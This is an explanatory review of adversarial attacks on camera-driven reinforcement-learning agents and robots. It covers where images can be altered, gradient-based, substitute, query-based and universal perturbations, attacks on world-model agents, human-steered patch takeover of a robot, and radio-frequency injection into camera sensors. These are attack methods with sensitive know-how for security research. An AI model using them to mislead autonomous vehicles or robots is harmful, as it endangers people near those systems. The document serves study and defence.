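# Attacks on the images an AI agent sees, through sensors, image software, wireless links and simulators

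## From camera image to action, and where the image can be altered

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make learned systems fail and how to protect those systems. Much of it concerns images. An attacker can change what a neural network recognises in a photograph by adding a faint, carefully computed pattern. *The Faults in Our π\*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) recounts that early in 2017 two research groups, one of them Behzadan and Munir's own, reported the same weakness in networks that choose actions from images. Such networks play video games from the screen, steer simulated cars and control robots. When a network that drives a car makes a mistake, the car may turn wrongly or fail to brake, and the next image shows the consequences.

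To exploit the weakness, an attacker needs access to the image. The camera's sensor turns light into an image, which then passes through an image processor, several pieces of software and sometimes a radio link before it reaches the network as numbers. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) briefly identifies some of these as places where an attacker could intervene, but the paper is mostly about how to compute the harmful changes.

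### Agents, rewards and policies

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It repeatedly receives data about its surroundings and chooses an action. The action changes the surroundings, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number that scores the outcome. In TORCS, a driving simulator that Xiao and colleagues used, the reward includes one part for progress along the road and another for collisions.

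The state is how the world is at a given moment, including where the car and the other vehicles are, how fast they move and how wet the asphalt is. The observation is what the agent receives about the state, here a camera image. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) separates the two with a partially observable Markov decision process. In this model, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′, and O(x|s) is the probability of observation x when the world is in state s. O includes the camera and all the electronics behind it. Because the agent learns about the state only through O, it can compare an image with other observations but not with the state itself.

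Training aims at the long run. The return from time t onwards is the sum of all later rewards, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the distant ones:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

With γ = 0.99, a penalty for a collision a hundred steps ahead still counts for about 37% of its full value, compared with almost nothing when γ = 0.9. The world and often the agent's own choices are partly random, so training seeks to maximise the expected discounted return E[R_t], which is the average over these random outcomes.

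The policy, written π, is the function that turns an observation into an action, or into probabilities over actions. In deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network. One widespread design, the deep Q-network, estimates the return that would follow each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The driving agent of Xiao and colleagues chose among nine actions this way. To mislead such an agent, an attacker must alter the image enough to give a different action the highest estimate, and a very small change may be enough when the top two estimates are nearly equal.

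### One frame on its way to the policy

The image pipeline is everything between the light entering the lens and the numbers entering the policy. An attacker has write access at any point in the pipeline where they can change the data. Changes made later in the pipeline go through less processing before they reach the policy.

The lens first focuses light from the road onto the sensor. In a scene attack, an attacker alters the objects in view, for instance by putting stickers on a sign. Dirt or a film on the lens alters the image but not the road. Light itself can also do harm, as in Behzadan and Munir's example of lasers that blind a self-driving car's cameras in sequence.

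The sensor is a grid of cells that turn light into electric charge. Circuits read the charges out and convert them into digital values. In an ordinary colour camera each cell sits under a red, green or blue filter, so at this stage every pixel has a reading for one colour only. An attacker can use radio-frequency interference to corrupt the data inside these circuits without breaking into any computer. This is called electromagnetic signal injection.

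The image signal processor (ISP), which can be hardware or software, then turns the raw readings into an ordinary colour image. It estimates each pixel's two missing colours from neighbouring cells, adjusts brightness and colour balance, and filters out noise. The image is often then compressed. These steps mix neighbouring pixels and smooth away fine irregularities, including faint computed patterns. An attacker who interferes before the ISP therefore has only loose control over the resulting image, while one who controls the ISP's software, or the programs that handle the finished image, can set pixel values directly.

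Some robots run the policy on an onboard computer, while others send their images by cable or radio to a computer elsewhere. An attacker who can intercept and replace data on that link can alter the images without touching either machine.

The policy rarely receives the image at full size. The image-based networks of Xiao and colleagues work on 84 × 84 pixels (7,056), while a full-HD frame has about two million. If the software shrinks the frame by averaging, each input pixel is the average of a block of just under 300 camera pixels, and an attacker who alters the full-size frame has to shift that average to change the input pixel.

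A single image does not show whether the vehicle ahead is moving, so the software combines several recent frames. The original deep Q-network for Atari games used four, according to Behzadan and Munir. The driving network in the 2019 experiments takes twelve layers of 84 × 84 numbers, which fits four colour frames of three layers each. If each decision adds one new frame and drops the oldest, every frame is used in four successive decisions. An attacker at the camera can alter each frame only once, so the same alteration affects all four decisions, whereas an attacker at the end of the pipeline can rewrite all 84,672 numbers in the stack for each decision.

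A simulator replaces the entire front end by computing the state of an artificial world and rendering images of it. There is no lens or sensor to interfere with, but anyone who alters the rendering program controls every pixel. Developers usually train agents in simulation, as Schott and colleagues note, so tampering there can affect what a policy learns as well as what it does on a particular run.

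### Observation attacks and the bound ε

An observation attack changes what the agent receives while the world stays as it is. Xiao and colleagues write it as the replacement of the observation s by

$$\tilde{s} = s + h(s; w), \qquad \|h(s; w)\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here s stands for the observation, although elsewhere the same letter denotes the state; papers often don't distinguish the two. The function h takes the current image and computes the change to make to it, using parameters w that the attacker learned beforehand. The double bars with the subscript ∞ denote the largest absolute change to any single number in the input, and the perturbation bound ε caps it. One way to stay within the cap is to define h as ε times a hyperbolic tangent, whose values always lie between −1 and 1.

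The 2019 experiments set ε, the most each pixel value may change on a scale from 0 to 1, to 0.005 or 0.01 for the Atari games Pong and Enduro, and to 0.05 or 0.1 for driving in TORCS. An 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, so a bound of 0.1 allows a shift of about 25 levels, while 0.005 allows a shift of one. The bound applies to each pixel value separately, so the attacker can alter the whole frame.

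An observation attack alters only the image the agent receives. Suppose a self-driving car approaches a lorry that has stopped in its lane, but the agent receives an image of an open road. The lorry is still there, the brakes work, and the policy responds as it learned to respond to an open road.

In an attack on actions, the agent sees a correct picture and chooses to brake, but the attacker changes the command before it reaches the brakes. Xiao and colleagues suggest this could happen through malicious hardware in the actuator, the part that carries out the command, or through a flaw in the Bluetooth connection to it. In an attack on environment dynamics, the picture and the command are both correct, but the car slides into the lorry because someone has changed the road surface. Xiao and colleagues tried a version of this in TORCS by varying road friction and bump size within 10% of the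 original values.

An attack on rewards happens earlier, during training. The attacker falsifies the score to reward the agent for closing in on stationary vehicles. The agent learns to do this, and months later it hits the lorry even though nothing is wrong with the camera, the brakes or the road. Behzadan and Munir give a simpler example. If the reward depends on the distance to the destination by GPS, false GPS signals teach the car to navigate wrongly. The reward is not used after training, so Schott and colleagues leave it out of their account of robustness in use.

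The borders between these classes are partly a matter of convention. Schott and colleagues count tampering with actions as a change in dynamics, because the policy then sees the world respond differently to the same command. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks into state, action, reward and model, where model attacks target the network itself. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reviews attacks on rewards and actions separately from attacks on observations. It cites a reward attack that can plant a harmful policy in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states. That result holds for agents that keep a table with an entry for every state, which is infeasible for an agent that works from camera images.

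A change in dynamics acts on the next state directly, whereas a change in the observation, as Schott and colleagues point out, alters the future only if it changes the agent's decision. A badly corrupted image may do no damage, for example, if the policy brakes just as it would have with the clean image. An attacker who alters observations therefore needs some idea of which changes will affect the decision.

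Xiao and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows the policy network's architecture and weights. In a black-box attack, the weights are secret. The attacker may or may not know the architecture, and may or may not be able to query the network, that is, feed it images and read its outputs. A black-box attacker still needs write access to the victim's images, so the term is misleading if it suggests an intruder with little access.

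### The three routes in the 2019 taxonomy

Xiao and colleagues sort attacks by the component under attack (observations, actions or dynamics) and by what the attacker knows. They also record whether each attack can run in real time, whether someone could apply it physically, and whether it uses earlier frames. Three sentences in the paper cover how an attacker could reach the pixels. A virus could change them in the software that processes photos from the sensor, or in the simulator that renders the environment. When images travel between robots and computers, "some communications can be altered by an attacker wirelessly". They add that researchers have already analysed some physical attacks on observations in autonomous driving.

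The support for this is thin. They cite nothing for the virus or the simulator. For the wireless link, they cite *Security Vulnerabilities in Bluetooth Technology as Used in IoT* by Lonzetta, Cope and colleagues (2018), a survey of weaknesses in the short-range radio standard Bluetooth. It covers cars, insulin pumps, door locks and toys, but includes neither a reinforcement-learning agent nor an altered camera image. Its closest case is a set of three flaws that the security researcher Jason Doyle found in Nest and Dropcam security cameras in 2017. Someone within Bluetooth range could use them to crash the camera or cut it off from its network, which would stop the owner from seeing the picture but would not replace it with a false one.

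The survey describes a case of data changed in transit, in which a researcher intercepted data between a fitness bracelet and its phone app and inflated the distance the wearer had walked on a treadmill. The case is a precedent for altering data in transit, but it didn't involve video. Lonzetta and colleagues give speeds of 1 to 3 megabits per second for most Bluetooth versions, and up to 24 for one. Uncompressed colour video of only 84 × 84 pixels at thirty frames per second already needs about 5. A robot that streams its camera to a distant computer would more plausibly use Wi-Fi, which the survey leaves to future work.

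Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), three of whom also co-wrote the 2019 taxonomy, gave an earlier driving example in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They put stickers on a stop sign that made an image classifier mistake it for a speed-limit sign. The classifier only named what was in the picture and did not steer anything. This is also a scene attack, because the sign itself changes and the camera records it correctly. Eykholt and colleagues assumed that an attacker might have no control over a vehicle's systems, whereas the virus and the wireless route both require access to them. They also warn that digital changes can be so small that a camera is unlikely to pick them up, so a perturbation of one or two brightness levels would probably be lost if it had to pass through a real lens.

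The 2019 experiments tested none of the routes, whether a virus, an intercepted link or a sabotaged renderer. All five test environments were simulations: two Atari games, TORCS, and two simulated bodies, HalfCheetah and Hopper, whose agents receive short lists of numbers instead of images. The attack code added its perturbation directly to the policy's input. In their summary table, Xiao and colleagues mark all ten observation attacks "No" under "Physical". That column shows whether they judged an attack physically feasible, not whether they tested it physically, since the single "Yes" goes to the attack on dynamics, which also ran only in simulation. Behzadan and Munir describe their own earlier white-box attack as a man-in-the-middle attack, in which an adversary between the environment and the agent replaces the observation on the way, but they too assume the adversary's position without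 testing how to reach it.

Each route therefore has to meet three conditions that an experiment at the policy's input can skip. First, the right values must reach the policy after the pipeline has processed them, which is easy to imagine for malware just in front of the policy but much harder for a radio transmitter aimed at a sensor. Second, they must arrive in time. A camera that delivers thirty frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame, and Xiao and colleagues rate three of their ten observation attacks as too slow for real-time use. Third, the changes must go unnoticed for as long as the attack lasts, both by people watching the video and by any program that checks it.

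## How the pixel changes are computed

An attacker who can alter the images must still work out which changes will mislead the policy, because random noise rarely does. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, added random noise to the frames of three Atari games, and the agents' scores did not drop significantly. Calculated changes of the same size, at most 0.01 per pixel, ruined the scores of eight of the nine agents they tested. An attacker who has the policy's weights can calculate such a change in about a millisecond, while one who can only feed the policy images and read its outputs may need thousands of trials for a single frame.

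### Following the gradient

The gradient of a network's output with respect to an image lists, for every pixel, how fast the output changes as that pixel gets brighter. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, used it against agents through the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which already existed for image classifiers. The change they add to an image x is

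$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the policy's weights, and y is the action the policy currently ranks highest. The loss J grows as the policy's output moves away from that action. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the full ε.

This is easiest to explain with a linear function g(x) = w·x, where g might be the gap between the estimates for the two best actions. Changing the image by η changes g by w·η. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker can raise g most by moving each pixel by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. This raises g by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A stack of four 84 × 84 frames has 28,224 numbers, so if the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01, changing each number by 0.005 shifts the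 gap by about 1.4. Real policies are not linear, but Huang and colleagues point out that deep networks often behave linearly over surprisingly large regions.

Attacking a deep Q-network requires an extra step because the agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value. A tiny change to one pixel almost never alters which action that is, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Huang and colleagues solved this by using the softmax function to convert the estimates into probabilities, with each action's probability proportional to e raised to its estimate. They used these probabilities only to calculate the attack, and the agent still took the action with the highest estimate.

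"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies" tested policies from three training algorithms on four Atari games. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most ε = 0.001 cut the score by half or more, and deep Q-networks tended to suffer most. The paper also tested a limit on the sum of all changes, which lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot. In Pong, the best change under this limit drew a fake ball below the real one.

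The attack at 0.001 requires access to the image after the software has converted it to decimal fractions. In an 8-bit image, 0.001 is 0.255 of a brightness level, so a pixel at level 120 becomes 120.255, which rounds back to 120. Huang and colleagues note that their altered frames are identical to the originals once converted to 8 bits. The 2019 experiments used 0.005, which is 1.275 levels, so a change of one whole level survives the rounding. At 0.01 the limit is two levels.

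An attacker can partly avoid the effect of rounding when the software shrinks the image. If each input pixel is the average of about 300 camera pixels, raising 77 of them by one level raises the average by about a quarter of a level. This fractional change is kept only if the software does not round again after averaging.

Xiao and colleagues repeated FGSM on their five simulated agents as a baseline for newer methods. Without an attack, the agents scored 21 in Pong (the maximum), 1,308 in the racing game Enduro and about 1,721 in TORCS. The HalfCheetah and Hopper agents, which receive no images, scored 8,257 and 3,061.

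### Training a network to produce the change

FGSM pushes the policy away from its preferred action without regard to what happens next. If the second-best action is nearly as good, the attacker gains little. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained a second network to produce the perturbation h(s; w) from the current image, and chose its weights w to make the victim's total reward as low as possible:

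$$w^* = \arg\max_w \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi(a|s+h(s;w))}\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The victim's own weights stay fixed. In effect, the victim and its surroundings together become a new environment, in which the attacking network learns by trial and error with every reward reversed. For a deep Q-network, the training reduces the squared error

$$L(w) = \Big(Q\big(s + h(s;w), a\big) - \big[-r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q\big(s' + h(s';w), a'\big)\big]\Big)^2$$

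where s′ is the next observation. The same formula with +r in place of −r, and without h, is the usual way to train a deep Q-network. If the error becomes small, the victim's estimates on altered images measure how harmful each action is. The agent still picks the action with the highest estimate, which is now the most harmful one.

In TORCS this attack did more damage than FGSM and caused a significant number of crashes. It is also quick to use, since each frame takes one pass through the attacking network. But it takes a long time to prepare, and the attacker needs the victim's weights and somewhere to run the victim for many episodes, in practice a simulator. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes a more indirect version. The attacker first looks for a "deceptive policy" that does as badly as possible at the task, then pushes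 the victim towards that policy.

### Attacking a substitute

An attacker without the victim's weights can train a substitute policy, calculate the perturbation on it and apply that perturbation to the victim's images. This often works because networks trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses. Huang and colleagues tested substitutes that had the victim's architecture and training algorithm but a different random initialization, and others trained with a different algorithm. The perturbations were less effective when the substitute was less like the victim, but in most of the games even those from a different algorithm lowered scores significantly, especially at larger ε. The attacker never queried the victim but did have access to its training environment.

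Xiao and colleagues made the substitute resemble the victim more closely by imitation. They recorded observations together with the victim's estimates for all actions, written q^T, and trained a substitute whose estimates q^S matched them. The training minimises

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_i^T}{\tau}\right) \ln \frac{\mathrm{softmax}(q_i^T/\tau)}{\mathrm{softmax}(q_i^S)}$$

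Each term is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they diverge. The temperature τ sets how strongly the victim's preferred action stands out. In TORCS, perturbations computed with substitutes trained to imitate the victim did more harm than those computed with independently trained substitutes, even when the imitating substitute had a different architecture.

Xiao and colleagues classify this as a black-box attack, but it uses a lot of information, including the agent's estimates for the eight actions it rejected. Someone watching a car from the pavement can see it turn left but cannot see those estimates. An attacker who imitated only the visible actions would learn much less from each frame.

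More recent results show that transfer can be uneven. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested whether perturbations transfer between robot policies that had learned by copying demonstrations instead of from rewards. In the task Can, a perturbation calculated on a diffusion policy, which builds its actions from random numbers, cut a simple copying policy's success rate to 1%, compared with 72% under random noise. In the easier task Lift, the simple policy still succeeded 93% of the time when attacked with a perturbation from the diffusion policy. Perturbations calculated on the simple policy cut the diffusion policy's success rate to 31% on Can but left it at 93% on Square, compared with 96% under random noise on Square. An attacker who cannot test a perturbation on the victim has no good way to predict how well it will transfer.

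### Estimating the gradient from queries

A finite-difference attack needs no substitute. The attacker brightens one pixel by a small amount δ, queries the policy, darkens the same pixel by δ and queries again. The difference gives an estimate of the gradient at that pixel:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} \approx \frac{L(s + \delta e_i) - L(s - \delta e_i)}{2\delta}$$

where L is the loss calculated from the policy's output, and e_i is an image with 1 at pixel i and 0 everywhere else. Repeating this for all pixels gives the whole gradient, which the attacker can then use as in FGSM.

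Estimating the gradient takes two queries per pixel, so one 84 × 84 layer takes 14,112, the figure Xiao and colleagues give. With a camera running at 30 frames per second, that is 423,360 queries a second, or one every 2.4 microseconds. Their driving network takes twelve such layers, so its full input would require 169,344 queries per decision, or more than five million a second if the agent decides at every frame. The Pong agent of Tekgul and Marchal took somewhat under 0.4 milliseconds to respond to a frame. At that speed, 14,112 queries run one after another would take about five seconds. A graphics processor can shorten this considerably by handling many images at once, but a small robot's computer is unlikely to finish within the 33 milliseconds between frames.

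Xiao and colleagues saved queries by using the tendency of influential pixels to lie close together. Their adaptive sampling method first tests a random selection of pixels. Wherever the gradient exceeds a threshold θ, it also tests the neighbouring pixels, then repeats the step from those. It needed about 1,230 queries per image with 10 rounds, and about 5,900 to 6,100 with 100 rounds. The attack did about as much damage as the full version, which makes sense because pixels with small gradients contribute little to the attack.

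They also proved that the method finds more influential pixels than random sampling does, provided that the neighbours of influential pixels are influential more often than pixels in general. For the total error of the estimated gradient they give the bound

$$\|\hat{\nabla} f - \nabla f\|_1 \le S_\theta C \delta^2 + (d - S_\theta)\,\theta$$

Here d is the number of pixels, S_θ is the number with a gradient of at least θ, and C is a constant that depends on how curved the function is. The first term comes from using a step of finite size, and the second from ignoring the weak pixels. The bound assumes that the search has found every influential pixel, but the search can miss a cluster that none of the random starting points touches.

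Even 1,230 queries per frame means about 37,000 a second, and Xiao and colleagues rate both the full and the adaptive version as too slow for real time. The attacker also needs a separate copy of the policy that accepts images and returns numerical outputs, because the car may act on trial images sent to the policy that is driving it. Xiao and colleagues expect such access to become more realistic as consumer products with learned policies come on the market.

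### One pattern for every frame

Attackers can avoid the deadline by calculating a universal perturbation in advance. This is one fixed pattern that misleads the policy when added to many different frames, so during the attack they only have to add it to each new image.

Xiao and colleagues produced such patterns from the first k frames of an episode. They averaged the gradients over those frames, took the sign and multiplied by ε:

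$$r = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_{s_i} J(s_i)\Big)$$

They then added the pattern r to every later frame. Where a pixel pushes the decision one way in some frames and the opposite way in others, its contributions to r largely cancel, so the pattern depends mostly on pixels whose influence keeps the same direction. Such pixels exist because consecutive frames resemble each other. Ten frames were enough for a strong attack in Pong. In TORCS, ten sometimes gave an inaccurate pattern but 60 worked reasonably well, and in Enduro 160 worked better than 60. At least one value of k, the number of frames used, gave a good attack in each environment, but an attacker would have to try several to find it.

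The same idea works with finite differences. The attacker makes the queries only on a few early frames, and can reduce their number further by using only some of those frames. Xiao and colleagues picked the 20% of frames in which the agent's estimated returns for the different actions varied most. Suppose an agent on an empty road estimates its returns for three actions at 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8. A wrong choice lowers its return by at most 0.2. Just before a collision, the estimates might be 5, 1 and −10, and a wrong choice can lower the return by 15. In TORCS, patterns computed from the frames with the largest variance did more harm than patterns from those with the smallest.

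Xiao and colleagues also offer a proof that frames with larger variance are better targets, but it assumes that a larger variance means a larger loss when the agent errs, which isn't always true. For three actions, estimates of 10, 10 and 0 vary more than estimates of 10, 5 and 5, yet switching from the best action to the second best reduces the estimated value by 0 in the first case and 5 in the second. The variance is a useful guide and easy to calculate, but the loss depends on which action the agent switches to.

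Some earlier attacks reduce the total computation by altering only the critical frames or every Nth frame during play. But a perturbation made for a particular frame must still be ready before the agent uses that frame. A pattern prepared in advance avoids this deadline, and the attacker can save it for moments when a wrong action would do the most harm.

Tekgul and Marchal measured how much time all this takes. Their attacker has the policy's weights and records one episode, then keeps only the frames in which the agent's preferences between actions are stronger than average. The calculation goes through these frames repeatedly. Whenever the current pattern fails to change the agent's action, it adds the smallest further change that would do so. With f as the estimate for an alternative action minus the estimate for the current one, that change is approximately

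$$\Delta r = \frac{|f|}{\|\nabla f\|_2^2}\,\nabla f$$

which raises f from a negative value to zero, the point where the agent is indifferent. The program then trims the pattern to stay within ε, and it stops when the pattern changes the action in 95% of the recorded frames.

They made two versions. UAP-S uses a separate pattern for each of the four frames in the agent's input, while UAP-O uses the same pattern for all four. They also prepared the averaged-gradient pattern of Xiao and colleagues before play instead of during it. The table shows their results for a deep Q-network playing Pong at ε = 0.01. The game ran at 60 frames per second, which left about 16 milliseconds for each frame. Without an attack, the agent won every game 21–0, a score of 21.

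| Attack | Preparation | Time needed during play | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM on every input | none | 1.3 ms | −21.0 |
| Averaged gradient, calculated during play | none | 5.3 s | −20.0 |
| Averaged gradient, prepared | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms | −21.0 |
| UAP-S | 36.4 s | 0.027 ms | −21.0 |
| UAP-O | 138.3 s | 0.027 ms | −19.8 |

Xiao and colleagues rated their averaged-gradient attack as fast enough for real time. According to Tekgul and Marchal's measurements, however, the attacker would have to freeze the game or let about a hundred decisions pass before the pattern was ready. The attack could still work after that delay, since a game of Pong in the 2019 experiments lasted over 1,600 steps. The delay matters more when the attacker wants to cause harm at one particular moment.

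FGSM is fast enough, but it calculates its change from the complete stack of four frames, and by then the agent has already stored the first three. The attacker would have to rewrite the agent's memory, and Tekgul and Marchal argue that anyone who can do that doesn't need subtle perturbations. Universal patterns avoid this problem because the attacker adds them to each frame as it arrives.

The agents tested decided once every four frames, so each frame had a fixed place in the stack. In an agent that replaces only one frame per decision, each frame moves through all four places. The separate patterns of UAP-S would then soon be in the wrong places, while UAP-O would still work because it uses the same pattern for every frame.

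Atari games are also unusually repetitive. To test more varied images, Tekgul and Marchal applied the prepared averaged gradient to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection for testing classifiers. It changed the classifier's answer for up to 30% of them, compared with a published 78% for the method behind UAP-S. In two simulated walking tasks, where the agents receive no images, the universal attacks needed an ε of at least 0.2 to work well. In these tasks, the attacker could only lower the agent's estimate of how good its situation was, which does not necessarily change the agent's actions.

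### Agents with a world model

Some newer agents use a world model instead of choosing their actions directly from the last few frames. They compress each image into a short internal description and learn how these descriptions follow one another, which lets them predict the results of their actions. A false image can therefore also distort the agent's predictions and its memory of what came before.

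Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WMAttack*, built an automatic search for attacks on such agents. It tries out several existing methods, most of which go beyond the single step of FGSM. The basic iterated attack, as *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) sets it out, repeats a small step of size α and trims the result to the permitted range each time:

$$x^{N+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(x^N + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^N, y))\big)$$

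An iterative gradient attack calculates a new gradient after every step, so it can follow the curves of a nonlinear network. WMAttack includes two refined versions of this attack and three other methods. One looks for the nearest image on which the agent would act differently, one is designed for world models, and one is a black-box method.

These attacks have many settings, and badly chosen settings make an agent look safer than it is. WMAttack starts with settings that worked on agents with similar internal behaviour. A small language model then proposes variations. WMAttack tests each one in complete episodes and uses the results to guide the next proposals. The attacker may alter only the images. The planned search covered changes of 2 to 20 brightness levels, but the best attacks found used up to 26.

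Guo and colleagues measure success as the drop in the agent's score divided by one plus the size of the original score. A value near 1 usually means that the agent lost its entire score, but the value can be higher if scores go below zero. For example, a fall from 20 to −20 gives 1.9. Against DreamerV3, a widely used world-model agent, WMAttack averaged 1.034 over 26 Atari games, compared with 0.497 for a competing automatic search and 0.446 for a random search. On 20 simulated movement tasks, WMAttack reached 0.682, compared with 0.319 for the competing search and 0.352 for the random search.

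The Atari figure is inflated by one game, PrivateEye, where the measure came to 7.146. Without it, WMAttack averages about 0.79 and its competitor about 0.42. Guo and colleagues tried six language models on these games, and the headline result comes from the best one. The other five gave averages from 0.715 to 0.916. WMAttack's advantage over the other searches is still large, but it took about 106 minutes to evaluate, compared with 77 for the competitor, and more than twice as long as the competitor on the movement tasks.

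The successful attacks all relied on the agent's internals. Guo and colleagues left the black-box method out of the main Atari runs because it took too long, and it was never the strongest on the movement tasks. In balancing a pole on a cart, the black-box method reduced the score by 0.001 on their measure, while the best attack reduced it by 0.510. They also searched for strong attacks without requiring each perturbation to be ready before the next frame. Many of the best ones take 20 or more gradient steps per image. Tekgul and Marchal measured 1.3 milliseconds for one FGSM calculation on a small network. At that speed, 24 steps would take 31 milliseconds, almost the whole interval between frames at 30 frames per second, and DreamerV3 is a much larger system.

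### Choosing the agent's actions

Most of these attacks only make the agent perform badly, but *CopyCAT* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2019) made Atari agents follow a policy chosen by the attacker. The researchers calculated a universal pattern for each action in advance. During play, the attacker's policy selects an action, and the attacker adds the pattern for that action to the image. The researchers assumed that the attacker could alter incoming observations but could not rewrite the agent's internal state, because they considered that ability too strong an assumption for realistic settings.

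In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) put a human in control of the patterns and tested them on a physical robot. They attacked diffusion policies, which learn from demonstrations. Such a policy starts with random numbers and refines them in several steps into a short sequence of movements, guided by the camera image at every step. Repeated refinement doesn't remove the effect of a false image, because the image influences each step. When Yin and colleagues increased the number of steps from 3 to 20, the effect stayed about the same.

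They prepared one square patch for each of four directions. For a direction c along axis d_c, with sign σ_c, they minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_c(\delta_c) = -\sigma_c\, \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\frac{1}{H_a}\sum_{t'=1}^{H_a} \hat{a}_{t',d_c}(o, \delta_c)\right]$$

Here â is the policy's planned movement when the patch δ_c is in the image, and H_a is the number of movements in the plan. The average runs over many recorded observations o. The planned movements only have to go in the chosen direction on average, so a patch does not have to produce an exact path. During the attack, a person watches the robot and holds down a key for the desired direction, which adds the patch for that direction to the image. When the person releases the key, the robot returns to its normal task.

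Four researchers each made ten attempts on each of four tasks, three in simulation and one in which an iRobot Create 3, a small wheeled robot, drove through a room. They steered the robot to a target of their own in every attempt. With two of the three versions of the policy on the physical robot, a single patch pushed the planned movement the right way in only about 75% of test images, but the researchers could correct the errors by pressing another key. When Yin and colleagues kept one patch on throughout a simulated task, the robot drifted steadily off course.

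An alternative attack, which tried to make the policy behave as if its goal had moved, failed in all 160 attempts. Yin and colleagues traced the failure to the policy, at least in the simulated task they examined closely. The policy had learned from demonstrations with a single fixed goal and planned almost the same movements wherever the goal was, so its plans gave the attack no useful example of how to reach a new one.

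Each patch covered a quarter of the image and could shift pixel values by 64 levels, or about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person viewing the camera feed would probably notice this. In one simulated task, a patch covering 11% of the image pushed the movement in the intended direction 94% of the time, but operators found it hard to complete the task with patches smaller than the original. The attackers had the policy's weights when they prepared the patches. The robot and the room were real, but the attackers inserted the patches digitally into the camera stream, so no patch had to pass through the lens, the sensor or the image processor.

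## Interference with the camera sensor

An attacker who cannot run software on a robot can still alter its images by disturbing the camera, either with radio waves that enter its circuits or with light or stickers in front of its lens. But the attacker has far less control over the image than is required by algorithms that calculate a separate change for every pixel.

### How radio waves get into a picture

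Every wire and metal track on a circuit board also acts as an antenna. A nearby transmitter induces a small voltage in it, which adds to the voltage that carries the image. The effect is strongest at frequencies where the wire resonates, and an attacker can look for these on another camera of the same model. Manufacturers shield and filter their products against accidental interference, but *GhostShot* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that commercial cameras can still be susceptible to deliberate signals.

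The effect on the picture depends on the type of sensor. A charge-coupled device (CCD) passes the charges from its cells one after another to an output circuit. The signal then travels as an analogue voltage through a long chain of electronics before a converter digitises it. A CMOS sensor, the type in phones and most other consumer products, typically digitises its readings on the chip and sends them out row by row. CCD cameras remain common in medicine, industrial inspection and astronomy.

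The long analogue path makes CCD sensors easier to manipulate precisely. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, describe the disturbed reading of a cell as

$$V = \alpha\,(C_l + C_m)$$

where C_l is the legitimate signal from the light, C_m is the signal that the attacker adds, and α is the gain of the amplifier. Because the readings leave the sensor in a fixed order, each moment corresponds to one place in the picture. A stronger signal at the moment when the camera reads a particular pixel makes that pixel brighter. The attacker can therefore draw by varying the strength of the signal over time, although the drawing suffers if the signal and the camera are not synchronised.

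A steady radio wave produces stripes instead of a drawing, because the camera measures it at regular intervals. If the wave has frequency f_in and the camera takes f_s readings per second, the readings contain a slower wave with the frequency

$$f_{alias} = |f_{in} - N f_s|$$

where N is the whole number that makes the result smallest. If f_in is an exact multiple of f_s, every reading catches the wave at the same point and the whole picture changes evenly. If it is 300 hertz off, the added brightness rises and falls 300 times a second, which makes ten horizontal bands in each frame at 30 frames per second.

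Köhler and colleagues could add clearly visible patterns only in the dark. Ren and colleagues added grey and coloured pictures in normal light by controlling the strength and phase of the interfering signal. They confirmed the attack on 15 commercial CCD cameras and used it to make computer vision systems detect road objects, forest fires and signs of cancer that were not there.

### Lost rows and colour strips

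In a CMOS camera, interference usually affects digital data as it travels from the sensor to the processor. Some pixels get wrong values and appear as noisy dots, or the processor loses an entire row. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *GlitchHiker*, traced camera glitches to this transfer and controlled their position, width and number on eight off-the-shelf camera systems.

Losing even one row out of two thousand upsets the colours, because the rows below move up by one instead of leaving a gap. Colour filters are usually arranged so that rows of red and green cells alternate with rows of green and blue cells. After a loss, the image processor treats each green-blue row as a red-green row and vice versa. The colours are wrong from there down to the next lost row, which restores the order.

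Suppose a red traffic light gives readings of 200 in the red cells and 20 in the green and blue cells. Inside the strip, the processor mistakes green readings for red and blue ones, so it sets both of those channels to 20. It takes half of its green values from red cells and half from blue cells, which gives an average of 110, so the red light appears green. Most of the scene takes on a purple tint instead.

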